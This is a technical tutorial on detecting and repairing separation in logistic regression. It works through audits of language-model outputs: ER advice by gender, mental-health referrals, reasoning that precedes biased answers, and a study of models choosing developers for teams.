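R's warning appears when a fitted probability is so close to 0 or 1 that the difference is near the limit of the computer's precision. In the lake data, the probability for one fee payer was 0.9999999, which was not close enough to trigger the warning. The warning can also appear when the data are not separated, as it did when Rusch and colleagues fitted a model to a classic dataset of 120 people. When they added an interaction, the data became separated, and R issued the same warning.

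### Two Python libraries

According to the *Pitfalls* page, statsmodels raises an error for logit and probit models when the predictors determine the outcome perfectly, but it has no check for quasi-complete separation. The page may be out of date on both points. The statsmodels source code now defines a warning for perfect separation, which suggests that the fit may continue. The printed summary can also include a note that the model perfectly predicts some fraction of the observations.

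Results can also depend on the package version. statsmodels' *Release 0.15.0* (2026) corrects a sign error in Newton's method, in a small adjustment meant to stabilise the calculation when the curvature is nearly zero. Separation makes the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) nearly singular, which is when the error matters most, according to the release notes.

Separation is easy to miss in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. According to the documentation page scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, the function applies the ridge penalty from the forecasting study by default. The penalty's strength λ is 1/C, where C is 1 unless the user changes it. The penalty keeps every coefficient finite, so the auditor sees no strange number that would suggest separation. For Gemini's answers to the 30 men and 30 women aged 38, the maximum of the penalised likelihood is as follows.

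| C | Coefficient for women | Odds ratio | Predicted ER rate for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | −1.79 | 0.17 | 6.0% |
| 10 | −3.65 | 0.026 | 1.2% |
| 100 | −5.58 | 0.004 | 0.2% |

The odds ratio of 0.17 reflects the default setting as much as Gemini's advice. The value looks plausible, and the function provides no standard errors that might reveal a problem.

Setting C to infinity removes the penalty, and the result then depends on the stopping rule again. In the development documentation for scikit-learn 1.10, C is replaced by alpha, which equals 1/C. Alpha also defaults to 1, and setting it to 0 removes the penalty. An auditor who reports coefficients from scikit-learn should state the value of C or alpha they used.

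### Testing for separation with a linear program

Unlike these checks, a linear program can test directly whether a dataset meets the definition of separation, before anyone fits a model. It finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and standard solvers handle such problems well.

The table shows the ten rows that UCLA OARC used. The last column gives each row's score under the weights that the test will find.

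| Outcome | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 7/3 |
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 8/3 |

For weights b₀, b₁ and b₂, the score of a row is b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ if its outcome is 1, and the same sum with the opposite sign if its outcome is 0. A positive score thus means that the row is on the correct side of the dividing boundary. The program is:

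maximise the sum of the ten scores, with every score ≥ 0 and every weight between −1 and 1

Setting all the weights to zero satisfies the constraints and gives a total of 0. The data are separated if and only if other weights can make the total positive. The limits of −1 and 1 keep the total from growing indefinitely.

This example is small enough to solve by hand. Let t = b₀ + 3b₁. The three rows with x₁ = 3 require

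- b₂ − t ≥ 0
- −t − 4b₂ ≥ 0
- t + b₂ ≥ 0

Adding the first and third conditions gives b₂ ≥ 0, and adding the second and third gives b₂ ≤ 0. So b₂ = 0, which forces t = 0 and b₀ = −3b₁. The other seven scores are then b₁ times the distance of x₁ from 3, so b₁ can't be negative, and the total is 24b₁. Because b₀ can't be less than −1, the largest possible b₁ is 1/3, and the maximum total is 8.

The solution is therefore b₀ = −1, b₁ = 1/3 and b₂ = 0. The data are separated. The intercept goes to minus infinity, the coefficient of x₁ to plus infinity, and the coefficient of x₂ is finite. The separation is quasi-complete because three rows, the ones Stata kept, have a score of zero under any weights that satisfy the constraints.

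Now suppose that one of the ten decisions, the row with x₁ = 4, had the outcome 0 instead. Its score would be −b₁, so b₁ would have to be 0. The maximum would be 0, and every coefficient would have a finite estimate.

Rusch and colleagues prefer a second program as the main test, because the first is less reliable when some predictors are exact combinations of others. The second program searches for a weight of at least 1 for each row, such that the rows with outcome 1 and those with outcome 0 have the same total weight, the same weighted total of x₁ and the same weighted total of x₂. If such weights exist, the data are not separated. In the altered data, weights of 34 for the row (1, 3, 1), 12 for (0, 3, 4), 23 for the altered row and 1 for each of the others meet these conditions. Both outcomes then have a total weight of 38, a weighted x₁ total of 134 and a weighted x₂ total of 50.

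With these multipliers, the multiplied scores add up to zero for any b₀, b₁ and b₂. If one row has a positive score, another must have a negative one, so no weights can separate the outcomes. The original data have no such multipliers, because the scores in the table are never negative and some are positive. The program minimises a shortfall v, the amount by which the multipliers may fall below 1. The minimum is 0 for the altered data and 1 for the original.

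### What detectseparation and divoRce report

detectseparation (2026), one of two R packages that carry out these tests, solves a linear program before fitting and lists each coefficient as finite, infinite or minus infinite. It can also refit a model with more and more iterations and divide each standard error by its value from the first fit. In the example in *Detect/check for separation and infinite maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression*, this ratio reaches 23 million for one variable and settles below 2 for the others.

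divoRce, the package by Rusch and colleagues, also reports whether the separation is complete or quasi-complete, which rows and predictors contribute to it, and in how many independent directions the likelihood keeps rising. It covers models with several unordered or ordered outcomes, and it works on a model that someone has already fitted.

divoRce can also calculate with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. Solvers return values such as 0.00000000000001 where the true answer is zero, so software needs a tolerance below which a value counts as zero. detectseparation uses 0.0001. When Rusch and colleagues lowered the tolerance to 10⁻¹⁶ for the lake data, the package reported both cost coefficients as infinite as well. With exact fractions, divoRce found that only the fee's coefficient was infinite.

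A cross-tabulation of each categorical predictor with the outcome would also have revealed the problem with the fee. It would have done the same for Rusch and colleagues' data on 6,544 Ohio voters, in which none of the 757 people whose household's party was unknown voted in 2004. R gave this category a p-value of 0.84, again without a warning. But tables of single predictors can miss separation that arises from a combination of them. In an Austrian survey of 300 people about sharing health data, the separation came from four respondents who claimed the highest knowledge and had little trust in their insurer, all of whom were unwilling to share. One of the coefficients involved was 0.86, which is not unusually large.

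The linear program is slow on large datasets, although the choice of solver often affects the time more than the number of rows does. For data on the diets of 219 alligators, with five possible outcomes, divoRce's main test took 83 seconds with its default solver and 0.14 seconds with a faster one. The full diagnosis of the Ohio data took more than half an hour with either solver. A quick check on the same voters took 0.42 seconds, but it used a different model, which had no separation, so the times are not directly comparable.

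Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis tried detectseparation on about 5.5 million flights with 37 predictors, and it had returned no result after 12 hours. That model had infinite estimates, so separation can occur even in a large dataset. For models with many thousands of dummy variables, Correia and colleagues replace the linear program with a series of least-squares regressions, which scale better. Most audits of AI systems have thousands of rows and a few dozen predictors, and a fast solver should usually be enough for these.

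### Nine regressions that converged

Published audits often mention convergence and nothing else about the fit. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) examines 11,943 pairs of a claim and a cited YouTube video from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on medical, economic and general topics. Three language models judged whether each video's transcript, title and description supported the claim. Depending on the judge and the topic, they found no support for between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims.

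Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello ran a logistic regression for each of the nine combinations of judge and topic to see which claims were unsupported, with eight predictors such as the claim's length and its similarity to the transcript. Claims more similar to the transcript were less likely to be unsupported in all nine regressions. They report that every model converged within 6 to 8 iterations and that all variance inflation factors were below 2, but no test for separation.

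Convergence alone does not rule out separation, as the lake data show. The number of iterations is better evidence. Under R's stopping rule, even one perfectly predicted claim would probably have made the optimiser run for at least ten iterations in models of this size. A looser rule could stop it sooner, so an audit that reports the number of iterations should also report the stopping rule.

The published standard errors are more convincing evidence against separation. If any of the nine models were separated, at least one standard error would probably be in the hundreds or thousands. The largest is 3.0, for transcript similarity in one of the economic models, where the coefficient is −11.6. The coefficient is this large because it describes a one-unit change in similarity, which is far larger than the typical difference between two claims. An increase of 0.1 multiplies the odds of an unsupported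 claim by 0.31, which is a strong but plausible effect. Separation is therefore very unlikely, and anyone could confirm this with a linear program because the data are public.

Even when the likelihood has a true maximum, the estimate can be poor. The percentages for each type of error imply that the data for one of the economic models include only 40 unsupported claims, or five per predictor. The 779 economic claims also came from just 109 queries, so many of them share a topic and perhaps a video, which ordinary standard errors don't account for. Convergence also doesn't show whether the researchers coded the predictors well. One predictor is the share of a claim's named entities that appear in the video's text, and claims with no named entities received a perfect score of 1. Such claims made up 79.2% of the medical claims, so the coefficient largely compares claims that name nothing with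 claims that name something the video doesn't mention.

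## Two repairs for separation in studies of chatbots

When a linear program shows that the data are separated, the auditor can change the estimation method or the regression model. A 2026 study of when chatbots refer distressed users to professional help used Firth's correction, which changes the estimation method. Another 2026 study looked for habits of reasoning that precede biased answers from language models, and it dropped the predictor that caused the separation.

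### Referrals after a disclosure of distress

In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) wrote 840 messages based on two standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety. The messages cover 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, with five phrasings for each symptom at each level. Severity ranges from 0, meaning no symptom ("I've been sleeping well"), to 3, the worst. Eight language models answered each message once. Six were fairly small, with downloadable weights, and the other two were GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Another model judged whether each answer recommended a mental health professional, recommended some other healthcare professional, or gave a helpline number. On 336 answers, its judgements agreed closely with a human annotator's.

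For each model and each type of referral, the regression was:

log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ + α₃C₃ + (41 symptom dummies)

Benson and colleagues wanted to know whether each step up in severity mattered, so they used backward difference coding, in which each coefficient compares a severity level with the one below it. With ordinary dummy variables and severity 0 as the reference, the coefficients would instead compare levels 1, 2 and 3 with level 0. A simple way to get backward difference coefficients is to let Cₖ be 1 for every message at severity k or above and 0 for the rest, for k = 1, 2 and 3. Moving from severity 1 to severity 2 then changes only C₂, so exp(α₂) is the odds ratio for that step.

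This coding also reduces the number of coefficients affected by separation. If a model never gives a helpline number at severity 0, only one severity coefficient, α₁, is infinite. Ordinary dummies would make all three infinite, because each compares a higher level with level 0. Every model made at least one referral at severity 0, for instance in reply to "My energy levels have not changed much", so the empty cells must be for particular types of referral. The symptom dummies can cause separation too. Each symptom has only 20 messages, and half the models rarely gave a helpline number, so they probably gave none for many symptoms.

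Benson and colleagues counted a model as responsive to a step if the p-value was below 0.05 after a correction for testing eight models.

| Type of referral | Severity 0 to 1 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any | All eight models responsive | Some models |
| Mental health professional | All eight | Many models |
| Other healthcare professional | All eight | Rarely |
| Helpline | Four models | Sometimes, in those four |

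The four models that often gave helpline numbers were Gemma-3-12B, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-OSS-20B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The models reacted much more reliably to the presence of a symptom than to its severity. But a non-significant step between severity levels is weak evidence that a model doesn't respond to severity. A model that already refers most people at severity 1 has little room to refer more. The odds can also rise clearly between levels 1 and 3 even if neither step is significant alone, which a test of α₂ + α₃ would check.

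The conversation's setting had the largest effect in the study. When the models were instructed to play a fictional character, referrals fell significantly in all eight, and by more than half in most. The drop was significant even for the most severe messages.

### How Firth's correction works

David Firth proposed the correction in 1993 to reduce bias, since maximum likelihood tends to put logistic coefficients too far from zero in small samples. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood:

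ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) + ½ log det(XᵀWX)

The determinant measures how much information the data carry about all the coefficients together. Each row has the weight p(1−p), which vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. When a coefficient goes to infinity under separation, the determinant shrinks to zero and its logarithm falls without limit. The log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so it cannot offset this fall, and the sum of the two peaks at finite coefficients. Touloumis (2026), in *Jeffreys-Type Penalized GEE for Correlated Binary Data with an Odds-Ratio Parameterization*, describes the penalty as a barrier.

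With two groups, A and B, the penalty takes a simple form. Let w be a group's total weight, n × p(1−p). The information matrix has rows (w_A + w_B, w_B) and (w_B, w_B), and its determinant is w_A × w_B. Half its logarithm is

½ log p_A + ½ log(1−p_A) + ½ log p_B + ½ log(1−p_B) + a constant

A log-likelihood contains log p for every yes and log(1−p) for every no. The penalty therefore has the same effect as adding half a yes and half a no to each group, or one half to each cell of the table.

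Among 38-year-olds, Gemini advised 10 of 30 men and none of 30 women to go to the ER. Adding 0.5 to each cell gives 10.5 men advised to go and 20.5 not, and 0.5 women advised to go and 30.5 not. The odds ratio for men against women is then (10.5 × 30.5)/(20.5 × 0.5), or about 31, whereas without the correction it is infinite.

In larger models the equation for each coefficient becomes

Σ [yᵢ − pᵢ + hᵢ(½ − pᵢ)] xᵢⱼ = 0

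where hᵢ is the leverage of row i, a measure of how strongly a decision influences its own fitted probability. Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026), in *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, explain this as two artificial copies of every row, one with a yes and one with a no, each with weight hᵢ/2. The leverages sum to the number of coefficients. The referral model has 45 coefficients, so the correction adds the equivalent of 22.5 referrals and 22.5 non-referrals to the 840 real answers.

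Recoding the predictors only multiplies the determinant by a constant, so the corrected fit is the same for any reference category. Benson and colleagues would have got the same predicted probabilities with ordinary severity dummies.

### Why a profile interval is better

The obvious interval for the odds ratio of 31 is the Wald interval computed from the corrected cells. The standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of 1/10.5 + 1/20.5 + 1/0.5 + 1/30.5, or 1.48, and nearly all of this comes from the 0.5 added to the empty cell. The interval runs from roughly 1.7 to 560, and the Wald test has a p-value of 0.02.

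To compute a profile interval, which needs no standard error, the software fixes the odds ratio at a trial value, re-estimates all the other coefficients, and records how far the penalised log-likelihood falls below its maximum. The interval contains every trial value for which the fall is less than 1.92, half the 5% critical value of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

| Method, after Firth's correction | 95% interval for the odds ratio | p-value |
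|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.7 to 560 | 0.02 |
| Profile and likelihood-ratio test | 3.7 to 4,100 | 0.0003 |

The two disagree because the penalised log-likelihood is lopsided. It falls by 1.92 at 2.1 below the estimated log odds ratio but only at 4.9 above it, because the data rule out small effects far better than huge ones. The Wald interval extends 2.9 in both directions, so it includes odds ratios near 2 that fit the data badly and leaves out very large ones that fit well. For the same reason, the Wald p-value is much too large here. Fisher's exact test, with a p-value of 0.0008, agrees with the likelihood-ratio test. Benson and colleagues were right to use likelihood-ratio tests and profile intervals throughout.

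The upper limit of 4,100 comes entirely from the penalty, so an auditor should report only that the men's odds were at least 3.7 times the women's.

### What the correction does to predicted rates

The correction adds an artificial no for every artificial yes, so it pulls predicted probabilities towards one half. In the example, the women's predicted rate rises from 0% to 1.6%, the men's from 33.3% to 33.9%, and the average from 16.7% to 17.7%. The distortion is far worse when a model has many coefficients and few events. Suppose one of the chatbots gave a helpline number in 8 of its 840 answers, a rate of 1.0%. The artificial rows would raise this to 30.5 in 885, or 3.4%.

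The usual repair is FLIC (Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction). It keeps the other coefficients and re-estimates the intercept by ordinary maximum likelihood, which makes the average prediction equal the observed rate again. For the ER advice, FLIC predicts 31.9% for men and 1.5% for women. The odds ratio is still 31 and the average is back at 16.7%, but each group's rate can still be wrong, and the gap between the groups is 30.4 points, compared with 32.3 before the correction and 33.3 in the raw data. A related method, FLAC, refits the model with an extra predictor that marks the artificial rows, so that their 50% rate has less influence on the predictions for real cases.

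Hashibe and colleagues show how much the choice matters when the outcome is rare. Of 2,717 patients who had joint surgery, 15 developed an infection. The table gives the estimated risk of infection if everyone smoked and if nobody did, adjusted for the patients' general health.

| Method | Everyone smokes | Nobody smokes | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.71% | 0.48% | 1.24 |
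| Firth | 2.16% | 0.51% | 1.65 |
| FLIC | 1.95% | 0.46% | 1.49 |
| FLAC | 1.47% | 0.49% | 0.98 |

Nobody knows the true risks in these data, so Hashibe and colleagues also simulated studies. With 2,500 people, an outcome rate of 0.5% and correlated predictors, estimated risks were off by 50% to 95% with Firth's correction and by 10% to 45% with maximum likelihood. FLIC and FLAC had smaller errors than plain Firth. The comparison makes maximum likelihood look better than it is, because it gave no estimate in the 83% to 90% of simulated datasets that were separated. The logarithm of the ratio of the two risks was off by at most about 3% with any of these methods. Firth's correction therefore estimates odds ratios well but rare rates poorly. The bias was negligible without separation and with more common outcomes, although Hashibe and colleagues could not say how rare an outcome must be before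 the bias matters.

Penalised estimates can also reduce statistical power. Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials*, found that several regression-based tests gave too many false positives in simulated clinical trials with at most 150 patients. Robust or penalised versions gave fewer false positives but missed more real effects.

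### The label that BiasTrace left out

The second study, *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), investigated which habits of reasoning lead a model to a stereotyped answer. Two Qwen3 models answered 31,372 multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social bias, both under a simple prompt and under a guided prompt that warned them about bias. Another language model labelled the written reasoning for six behaviours, including overthinking (such as going back over the same options more than three times) and bias acknowledgement (mentioning that the reasoning might rest on a stereotype). The outcome was 1 if the final answer was both wrong and in line with the stereotype, which happened in about 900 of 125,487 cases (0.72%).

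A logistic regression with all six labels did not converge stably. Ramineni and colleagues traced this to quasi-complete separation, since bias acknowledgement predicted the outcome almost perfectly in a subset of the cases. They fitted the model in three ways:

- by maximum likelihood with all the labels, which did not converge properly
- with a lasso penalty, which gave stable coefficients but no valid p-values
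- by maximum likelihood without bias acknowledgement.

They reported the third fit because it converged and gave p-values they could interpret. The choice made little difference to the coefficient for overthinking, which was about 2.06 in all three fits, and they report that the other coefficients were stable too. In the published model the coefficient is 2.02, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 7.6 under the simple prompt when the question contained enough information to answer it. Under the guided prompt the odds ratio was ten times as large.

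The standard warning against this repair is that omitting a strong predictor biases the remaining coefficients. Hashibe and colleagues list the repair among forms of "deliberate model misspecification" that can remove separation but introduce another bias. Schnuerch and colleagues point out that even if the dropped predictor is unrelated to the others, an odds ratio that ignores it lies closer to 1, because odds ratios are non-collapsible. If the dropped predictor is related to the others, the distortion can be much larger, as in these invented data.

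| Reasoning | Acknowledges bias | Cases | Biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | No | 500 | 100 |
| Overthinking | Yes | 500 | 0 |
| No overthinking | No | 900 | 45 |
| No overthinking | Yes | 100 | 0 |

No answer is biased when the reasoning acknowledges bias, so the label for acknowledgement has an infinite coefficient. The 600 cases with that label then have no effect on the coefficient for overthinking, which comes from the other 1,400 cases and corresponds to an odds ratio of (100/400)/(45/855), or 4.75. If the analyst drops the label from the model, all 2,000 cases affect the estimate, and the odds ratio is (100/900)/(45/955), or 2.36. It falls by about half because overthinking and acknowledgement tend to occur together.

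Comparing the fits with and without the label would reveal this, because the coefficient would move from 1.56 to 0.86. Ramineni and colleagues made that comparison, and it is better evidence than it might seem because the finite coefficients usually converge even under separation. Their finding about overthinking therefore probably holds despite the omission. Its published p-value is less trustworthy, because the standard errors treat four answers to the same question as independent.

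The main loss is that the study does not show whether a model that notices a possible stereotype then avoids it, which is one of the more interesting questions it could have settled. Its other results suggest that the answer depends on the prompt. Under the simple prompt, cases that combined bias acknowledgement with overthinking and outside knowledge about a social group had up to 34 times the baseline rate of biased answers. Under the guided prompt, acknowledgement did not appear in any of the riskiest combinations.

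Firth's correction would have kept the label in the model and barely changed the predictions. The model included interactions between the labels and both the prompt and the type of question, so the full version probably had 31 coefficients. The correction would have added about 15 artificial biased answers to the roughly 900 real ones and raised the average prediction from 0.72% to 0.73%. A likelihood-ratio test on the label and its interactions would then have given the missing p-value. Running the linear program first would also have been worthwhile. If acknowledgement predicted the outcome almost but not quite perfectly, the estimates are finite and a better optimiser might have reached them. If only one interaction was separated, dropping that term would have been enough.

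### Other penalties and exact regression

Several other penalties also keep estimates finite. The lasso is like a ridge penalty but uses the coefficients' absolute values instead of their squares, which can set some of them to exactly zero. Other penalties take the form of a Bayesian prior, a statement of which coefficients are plausible before seeing the data. The log-F(m,m) prior adds mβ/2 − m log(1+e^β) to the log-likelihood for each coefficient β. This is equivalent to adding m artificial cases, half with the outcome yes and half no, in which that predictor is 1 and everything else, including the intercept, is 0. With m = 1, the prior gives 95% probability to odds ratios between 1/648 and 648, and with m = 2 the range narrows to between 1/39 and 39. A Cauchy prior is a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, so it allows an occasional huge coefficient.

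Exact logistic regression uses no penalty. It extends Fisher's test to several predictors by considering every arrangement of the outcomes that keeps certain totals fixed. These approaches give very different odds ratios for the same 60 answers. In this comparison, only Firth's method penalizes the intercept.

| Method | Odds ratio, men against women |
|---|---|
| Cauchy prior, scale 2.5 (most probable value) | 37 |
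| Firth | 31 |
| log-F(1,1) | 29 |
| Exact regression (median-unbiased estimate) | 19 |
| log-F(2,2) | 15 |
| Lasso, λ = 1 | 12 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 (scikit-learn's default) | 6 |

All of them indicate a large effect, but its size depends on the method because the data put no upper limit on it. It also depends on the strength of the penalty, so adding 0.1 to each cell instead of 0.5 would raise Firth's odds ratio from 31 to 151. An auditor can't choose the strength from the data. Touloumis tried cross-validation on a trial where all four women on the active treatment had good results at every visit. Weaker penalties gave better predictions for these women but worse ones for the other patients, so the overall score barely changed. An auditor should choose the method before seeing the results and report how much the estimate changes under one alternative.

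The log-F prior usually does not penalize the intercept, so the average prediction equals the observed rate without a correction like FLIC. *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* (Rahman and Sultana, 2017) reports simulations with 120 people and an outcome rate of 5.5%. Firth's correction and log-F(1,1) underestimated the coefficient of a yes-or-no predictor by 3% to 4%, log-F(2,2) by 21%, and ridge by 35%. Ridge still had the smallest mean squared error because its estimates varied least.

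Ridge also failed to converge in up to 51% of the simulated datasets, compared with 13% for maximum likelihood. This is surprising, because a ridge penalty of fixed strength always gives finite estimates. Rahman and Sultana suspect separation. The failures probably arose because they chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation, which can favour almost no penalty when the data are separated.

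Results from ridge, lasso and log-F penalties depend on how the analyst codes the predictors. If Benson and colleagues had used one of these penalties, they would have got different results from severity steps than from ordinary dummies. The Cauchy prior has the same weakness. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a coefficient has no posterior mean under this prior if its predictor separates the outcomes by itself, as gender does here. Software can then report the most probable value, but an average of simulated values would never converge.

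Exact regression avoids these choices, and for the ER advice it gives the same interval as Fisher's test, with no artificial upper limit. But with a continuous predictor, there is often only one arrangement of the outcomes that keeps the totals fixed, and the method then gives no information. It also becomes impractical to compute for models as large as the one for referrals. For most audits with separation, Firth's correction with profile intervals is the best default, and log-F(1,1) is a reasonable alternative when predicted rates matter.

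### Penalties when decisions are correlated

None of these methods allows for correlated decisions by itself, and the obvious remedy, a cluster-robust standard error, can be much too small. It is calculated from the residuals, which are all close to zero in a group with identical answers, so the group appears to be measured almost perfectly. For the ER advice, the robust standard error after Firth's correction is 0.43 instead of about 1.5, even when each answer is its own cluster. The interval shrinks to between 14 and 72, which is far too narrow.

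Touloumis combined a Firth-type penalty with generalised estimating equations, a regression method that allows for correlation within clusters. Earlier versions measured this correlation with a coefficient that shrinks towards zero under separation, as the residuals vanish. Touloumis instead used odds ratios between pairs of decisions, calculated directly from the pooled data after adding one half to each cell.

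The simulations used 30 to 500 clusters of four decisions each, with 10,000 datasets for each design. Under separation, the ordinary equations failed every time, while the penalised equations converged in at least 99.87% of datasets. When one predictor completely separated the outcomes, the penalised method always detected its effect and almost never found an effect for an irrelevant predictor.

Even when the models converged, their intervals could be unreliable. Under quasi-complete separation with 30 clusters, the 95% intervals for a second predictor, which did not cause the separation, contained the true value only 81% to 91% of the time. These intervals used the default penalty and standard errors adjusted for small samples. Without the adjustment, coverage fell to between 71% and 78% in the harder of the two designs. With 500 clusters, coverage was about 94%. The simulations used a probit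 link, which is similar to the logit, so the exact figures may differ for logistic regression.

The referral study has this problem too. Five phrasings of one symptom at one severity are likely to get similar answers. When Benson and colleagues compared conversational settings, they allowed for this by averaging the results for each symptom, but their severity regressions treat every answer as independent. In the versions with added context, each message appears five or ten times, and Benson and colleagues attribute the larger number of significant steps to more precise estimates. Some of that precision probably comes from counting the same message repeatedly. Clustering by symptom would be the natural check, but there are only 42 symptoms, and in Touloumis's harder design the intervals were still too narrow with both 30 and 50 clusters.

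## Language models selecting software teams

The referral study counted some messages up to ten times. Another audit gave its models every case ten times and treated all the answers as independent. *Once Upon a Team*, from the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, investigated whether developers' countries and pronouns affect which developers a language model picks for a team. It reports more checks on its regressions than most audits do, but its published estimates contradict some of those checks.

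### Six developers from a list of ten

The researchers collected public profiles from GitHub, a site where developers share code. They kept profiles with an English biography, recognised pronouns and a location in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India or Nigeria. They then drew 1,000 at random and divided them into 100 groups of ten, with two people from each country in every group.

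GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all cheap models that newer ones have since replaced, acted as recruiters. Their instructions were to pick exactly six people from each list of candidates and give each of the six a task. Each model received every list ten times, producing 1,000 teams and up to 10,000 rows of data per model, with one row per candidate per run.

The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for each model, with selection as the outcome. The predictors were country, pronouns and features of the biography: its length and sentiment, years of experience, scores for seniority and education, and mentions of employers, projects, GitHub activity and various technologies. The table gives the odds ratios for pronouns relative to "he/him" and for countries relative to the United States.

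| Group | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| They/them | 0.04 (0.02–0.06) | 0.18 (0.12–0.25) | 0.04 (0.02–0.06) |
| She/her | 1.05 (0.95–1.17) | 1.10 (0.98–1.23) | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) |
| She/they | 2.89 (1.42–5.87) | 0.80 (0.39–1.66) | 1.14 (0.60–2.17) |
| Any/all | 72,306 (0–∞) | 0.36 (0.09–1.34) | 2.49 (1.00–6.23) |
| She/her/they/them | 3×10⁻¹⁵ (0–∞) | 0.07 (0.01–0.54) | 25 million (0–∞) |
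| Brazil | 1.43 (1.24–1.64) | 1.54 (1.33–1.80) | 1.02 (0.88–1.17) |
| India | 1.05 (0.92–1.21) | 1.52 (1.31–1.77) | 1.06 (0.92–1.22) |
| Nigeria | 1.39 (1.21–1.60) | 1.54 (1.32–1.80) | 1.46 (1.26–1.69) |

All three models strongly disfavoured candidates who use "they/them" and favoured Nigerians over Americans. Only GPT disfavoured those who use "she/her". The paper's introduction describes Nigerian candidates as less likely to be selected and British ones as consistently favoured, but the regressions showed the opposite for Nigeria and no significant difference between the United Kingdom and the United States.

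The researchers also compared the other groups with one another and say they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. But they mark a gap between Brazil and the United Kingdom as significant with a z-value of 2.01, which is below the corrected threshold of 2.64 for six pairs of countries. The tables list seven pronoun groups besides "he/him", which makes 21 pairs and a threshold of 3.04. At that threshold, the only significant gaps between these groups involve "they/them".

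### The reported checks

All variance inflation factors were well below 3. The researchers checked for perfect separation and report finding none. They assumed linearity for numeric predictors such as biography length because these are easy to interpret, and independence because each profile belongs to a different developer.

The assumption that the log-odds of selection change linearly with years of experience needed a test. For GPT, each extra year multiplies the odds of selection by 0.96, so ten years would multiply them by 0.66. It would be odd for a recruiter to penalise experience this steadily. Many biographies probably don't mention years of experience, and if the script recorded zero for those, the model treats people who left it out as beginners. A dummy variable for biographies that give a number would separate these people from actual beginners.

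The low VIFs have no bearing on separation, because a VIF is calculated from the predictors alone and separation depends on the outcome.

### Three intervals from zero to infinity

Three pronoun coefficients have 95% intervals from zero to infinity, which is typical of separation. On the log scale, the estimates are 17.0 for "she/her/they/them" under GPT, and 11.2 for "any/all" and −33.4 for "she/her/they/them" under Claude. These numbers only show where the optimiser stopped. The simplest explanation is that GPT picked everyone in the "she/her/they/them" group in every run, while Claude never picked anyone in that group and always picked everyone in the "any/all" group.

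The researchers may have missed this because their software gave no warning. They used BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the log-likelihood from successive slopes. BFGS is an option in statsmodels, which may not check for quasi-complete separation.

The DeepSeek results suggest that the "she/her/they/them" group is a single developer, whom GPT picked ten times, DeepSeek once and Claude never. The group's coefficient for DeepSeek is finite, and *Once Upon a Team* gives the difference from "she/her" as −2.77 with a z-value of −2.62, so the standard error is about 1.06. One developer picked in one run out of ten would give a standard error of √(1/1 + 1/9), or 1.05. The odds would be 1/9, and dividing them by the odds ratio of 0.07 gives 1.6, close to the 1.5 that a 60% selection rate implies.

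If so, DeepSeek's odds ratio of 0.07 is more misleading than the infinite ones. An odds ratio of 25 million looks wrong, but 0.07 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.54 looks like an ordinary significant finding, and the paper reports it as one. The ratio can't show how DeepSeek treats people with these pronouns, because the same person also has a particular name, biography and place in a group.

Neither of the usual repairs would help. Firth's correction would reduce GPT's odds ratio from 25 million to about 14, but the estimate would still describe only one person. A cluster-robust standard error would be far too small, because the residuals of a person who makes up a whole category add up to zero. An auditor could merge the rare pronoun groups, or leave them out of the regression and list how often each model picked each person.

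The paper gives no counts for the pronoun groups, but its replication package is meant to contain all the data and code. A table of developers and selections for each pronoun group and model would show which groups are separated and how large each group is. For "they/them", the published standard errors imply roughly 20 to 30 developers, if those developers were otherwise typical. That is enough to take the result seriously, but far fewer than 10,000 rows might suggest.

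Separation in the rare groups does little harm to the rest of the table.

### Ten runs are not ten people

The 1,000 profiles do belong to different developers, but the regression has up to 10,000 rows, and ten of them describe each person. Suppose the ten residuals for one developer each have variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is

10v + 10 × 9 × ρv = 10v × (1 + 9ρ)

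For m runs, the last factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. A developer's pronouns and country never change between runs, so the variances of their coefficients grow by the same factor. If ρ is 0, the ordinary standard errors are right. If each model always made the same choice, ρ would be 1 and the standard errors should be √10, or about 3.2, times as large.

The odds ratio of 0.79 for "she/her" under GPT has a z-value of about −4.5. It stops being significant at the 5% level when the design effect exceeds (4.5/1.96)², or about 5.4, which happens when ρ is above 0.49. The next table gives the same calculation for several findings. Because the study doesn't report ρ, these figures are an illustration, not a reanalysis.

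The last column converts ρ into the share of candidates on which two runs make the same decision. With a selection rate of 60%, this share is 52% for unrelated runs and 1 − 0.48 × (1 − ρ) in general, if the predictors explain little of the outcome.

| Finding | Odds ratio | z | Not significant if ρ exceeds | Agreement between two runs at that ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, she/they | 2.89 | 2.9 | 0.14 | 59% |
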